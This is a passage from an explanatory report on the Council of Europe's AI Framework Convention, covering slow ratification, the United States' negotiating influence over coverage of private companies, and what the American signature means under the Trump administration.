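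Canada, Japan and Uruguay are signatories from outside the Council of Europe. Canada usually puts a treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The constitutions of Japan and Uruguay require approval by the legislature.

### Why ratification is slow

The best-documented cause of delay is the need to change domestic law. Switzerland will have taken about two years from deciding to ratify to publishing a draft, and the draft only begins the legislative process. The EU moved faster largely because the AI Act was already in place. A country that must first set up a supervisor and an impact assessment is much less ready to ratify.

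Legal work cannot fully explain the delays, however, because the British government plays down the need for it and still has not ratified the Convention. Low priority is the more likely cause in Britain. Ministers have presented the Convention as compatible with what they already do, which makes it easy to support but gives them little reason to hurry.

The rules on entry into force may add to the problem. A government that ratifies now takes on the political burden immediately, but gets no seat in the Conference of the Parties until enough others have ratified for the convention to enter into force. A government that waits can see how the United States and the other signatories behave, and faces no legal penalty for waiting. This is an inference from the incentives, and neither the Swiss nor the British government has given it as a reason. Early ratifiers do get a say in the Conference's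 rules, which is a modest incentive to ratify sooner.

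## The United States' signature since 2025

The United States had more influence on the Convention than any other country outside the Council of Europe. President Biden's administration negotiated it and signed it less than five months before he left office. President Trump's administration has neither ratified it nor withdrawn the signature.

### What American negotiators wanted

American negotiators wanted the Convention to bind governments and to cover private companies only if a country chose to include them. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, and Congress was still debating whether to regulate companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on seven anonymous interviews, reports that the negotiators could accept binding rules for companies only when those companies acted on behalf of public agencies.

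Stoyanova shows that the drafts of 2022 and early 2023 went much further, covering both public and private actors and giving individuals specific rights, such as human review. The draft of July 2023 no longer covered companies directly and omitted most of these rights. About five weeks earlier, the United States had proposed that the Convention cover only AI used by or for the state, unless a party declared otherwise. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), a report for the news site Euractiv, quotes the proposal and notes that an opt-in was attractive partly because no government would have to exempt its companies publicly.

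The timing suggests American influence, but this can't be confirmed because the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential. The United States had asked for closed drafting sessions, which shut out civil society groups, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a party opted out. Talks stalled over this in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

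The compromise in Article 3(1)(b) gave the United States most of what it wanted. A party may decline to apply the Convention's own obligations to companies, but it must still address the risks companies create, which the American proposal would not have required. Because of this remaining duty, neither Hoxtell's label, "opt-in", nor the label "opt-out", used in The Loop's political science blog post *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, quite fits.

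Hoxtell's interviewees recalled American officials arguing that the Convention should cover national security uses of AI, so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this, and the Americans gave way. If this account is right, Europe is mainly responsible for the security exemption.

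### Whether the concessions were worth making

Critics doubted that the United States would ever ratify the convention even before the Committee of Ministers adopted it in May 2024. In *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, Lamont (2024) found it difficult to envision the Senate approving any major new human rights treaty, however much the negotiators softened this one. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, warned that weak coverage of companies would be "a blank check for Big Tech".

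The Council of Europe said the choice given to parties was necessary because legal systems differ around the world, in a release reproduced on CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Many EU governments also preferred a flexible treaty with many members to an ambitious one with few. They gave up little at home by doing so, because the AI Act would apply there anyway.

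The signatures partly support this defence. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom all backed the American position on companies, and all four signed. The British signature is the most useful because the United Kingdom is a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification would count toward the three required from member states. But none of the four has ratified, so no state from the group that asked for the flexible wording is a party yet.

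### What the signature commits the country to

Deputy Secretary of State Richard Verma signed the Convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The US State Department (2024) presented it as a shared baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments". The signature does not oblige the United States to carry out the Convention's duties, such as documenting AI systems or reporting to the Conference of the Parties.

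Signing the convention may create a narrower duty than ratifying it would. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. The State Department still regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, but some American lawyers dispute that Article 18 is customary law.

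Even if the duty applies, it is hard to breach. In the usual example, a state that has signed a treaty to return a work of art may not destroy the work before ratifying. The AI Convention requires governments to adopt or maintain measures, and few acts today would prevent a future government from doing so.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but a later president could issue a similar one. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new instructions that still required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and assess their effects. For the private sector, Trump's AI pact of September 2026 lets technology companies regulate themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The EU's approach is very different, but the Convention allows voluntary measures for private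 actors, so self-regulation alone would not defeat the Convention's purpose.

### How a government renounces a signature

The Convention has a procedure for parties that want to withdraw, but none for signatories that decide not to become parties. In practice, these signatories notify the depositary in writing.

The United States has announced several times since 2000 that it would not join a treaty it had signed. The Clinton administration signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, George W. Bush's State Department informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". The first Trump administration sent a nearly identical letter about the Arms Trade Treaty on 18 July 2019, almost three months after Trump announced the decision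 in a speech. These letters suggest that American officials took a signatory's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties seriously enough to end it formally.

The UN's treaty records still list both signatures and mention the letters in notes, so a listed signature does not prove that the government still stands by it. For the AI Convention, Overheid.nl's record of 23 October 2026 showed only the original US signature, with no renunciation or declaration by the United States.

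### Two routes to ratification

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty once two thirds of the senators present have consented. The United States followed this process for the Convention on Cybercrime, which it signed in November 2001. President George W. Bush sent the convention to the Senate two years later, the Senate consented in August 2006, and the United States ratified it that September. The process took almost five years, even though Bush supported the treaty throughout and considered existing US law sufficient to implement it.

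The other route is an executive agreement, which the president concludes under existing laws or presidential powers, without a two-thirds vote. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, arguing that the United States could meet its obligations under existing law. Either route is valid under international law, since the choice between them is a domestic matter.

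It is not publicly known which route the Biden administration had in mind for the AI Convention. The State Department's announcement of the signature did not mention ratification. In a short note, the American Society of International Law assumes that the legislature would have to vote, but it makes the same assumption about the United Kingdom, where no vote in favour is necessary. The note does not discuss an executive agreement.

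The American negotiating position would have suited an executive agreement fairly well, because it stayed close to what the government could already do under existing law. However, presidents have usually sent major human rights treaties to the Senate, and senators would probably have objected to being bypassed.

Seeking Senate approval presents a separate difficulty, because senators often attach reservations to human rights treaties to limit their effect, and the Convention permits only one. That reservation lets a federal state adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. It would help with matters that fall under the powers of the 50 American states, but would leave sceptical senators few other ways to limit the treaty's effect.

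### What the Trump administration has done

The administration has repeatedly opposed international AI rules, but none of its main documents and speeches on the subject names the Convention.

On 4 February 2025 Trump ordered a review of American membership in international organisations and of all treaties to which the United States is a party. The order's wording does not cover the Convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified. A week later, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration.

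The White House complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations". The plan lists the United Nations, the G7 and several other bodies, but not the Council of Europe. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

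The administration's action most closely related to the Convention was Trump's order of 7 January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The administration had thus looked at the Council of Europe's work and chosen to leave one part of it, without mentioning the AI treaty. This is only weak evidence that it wants to keep the signature, because an unratified treaty places no burden on the United States and officials may simply have seen no reason to act. In its legislative framework of March 2026, which concerns domestic law, the White House asks Congress for national AI rules that would override many state laws.

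The administration does pursue international agreements on AI when they serve its economic and security aims. In November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, which covers chips, minerals, energy and ports, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The declaration sets up working groups but imposes no binding export controls.

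All this makes ratification under Trump very unlikely, as Hoxtell also concluded from an interview with a government participant in the negotiations. But it does not amount to renouncing the signature. Article 18 requires a clear intention not to join a particular treaty, and Kratsios's objection to "centralized control" applies poorly to a Convention that leaves each party to write its own rules. The administration could remove any doubt with a short letter to the Secretary General.

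### What American absence changes

The Convention can enter into force without the United States. A US ratification would not count toward the required three from member states, because the United States is not a member of the Council of Europe. Canada, Japan or a fourth member state could supply the one other ratification still needed.

The effect on the treaty's reach is more serious. Hoxtell warns that without major countries outside Europe, the Convention risks becoming a purely European instrument. Without U.S. ratification, it would not bind the American government's use of AI, for example in deciding who receives benefits. The loss of coverage is smaller for companies, since the United States would almost certainly have chosen "other appropriate measures" over applying the Convention's obligations to them. American companies operating in Norway or the EU will still face the rules those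 parties adopt.

The United States also now looks unlikely to pay for outreach on the AI treaty. The Council of Europe had hoped it would, as it did for the Convention on Cybercrime, according to an anonymous source quoted by Bertuzzi. Outreach matters most for countries that took no part in the negotiations and have few officials working on AI.

It is harder to tell whether the American position discourages other governments. Ten of the 21 signatories signed after Trump returned to office, including Canada and Japan on the day of Vance's speech in Paris. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana, South Korea and others expressed interest in becoming observers of the Council of Europe's work on AI. But Uruguay is the only country outside the Council of Europe to have signed since February 2025.

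Governments can sign the Convention and still cooperate with Washington, as Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom have done by also signing the supply-chain declaration. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that European governments have been warier of the American initiative. Ratification shows more willingness than signature, and the American example probably discourages it somewhat, because a government already in no hurry can point to the largest signatory's inaction. But Switzerland's delay comes from its own legislation, and British ministers have not cited the United States as a reason for their delay.

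### What the 2026 elections can change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The new Congress can hold hearings on the Convention and question the State Department about its plans. It can also pass laws that bring American practice closer to the Convention's requirements, though Trump could veto them.

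Congress cannot ratify the Convention or force the president to do so. The Senate can consent to a treaty only after a president has submitted it, and Biden did not submit this one. If a president did submit it, consent would take 67 votes with all 100 senators voting, so it would need substantial Republican support. Joining by executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote but would still depend on the president.

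American policy is therefore unlikely to change before Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his administration leaves the signature in place, a later president could still seek ratification, since the Convention sets no deadline for it. The United States, for example, signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it until 1988.
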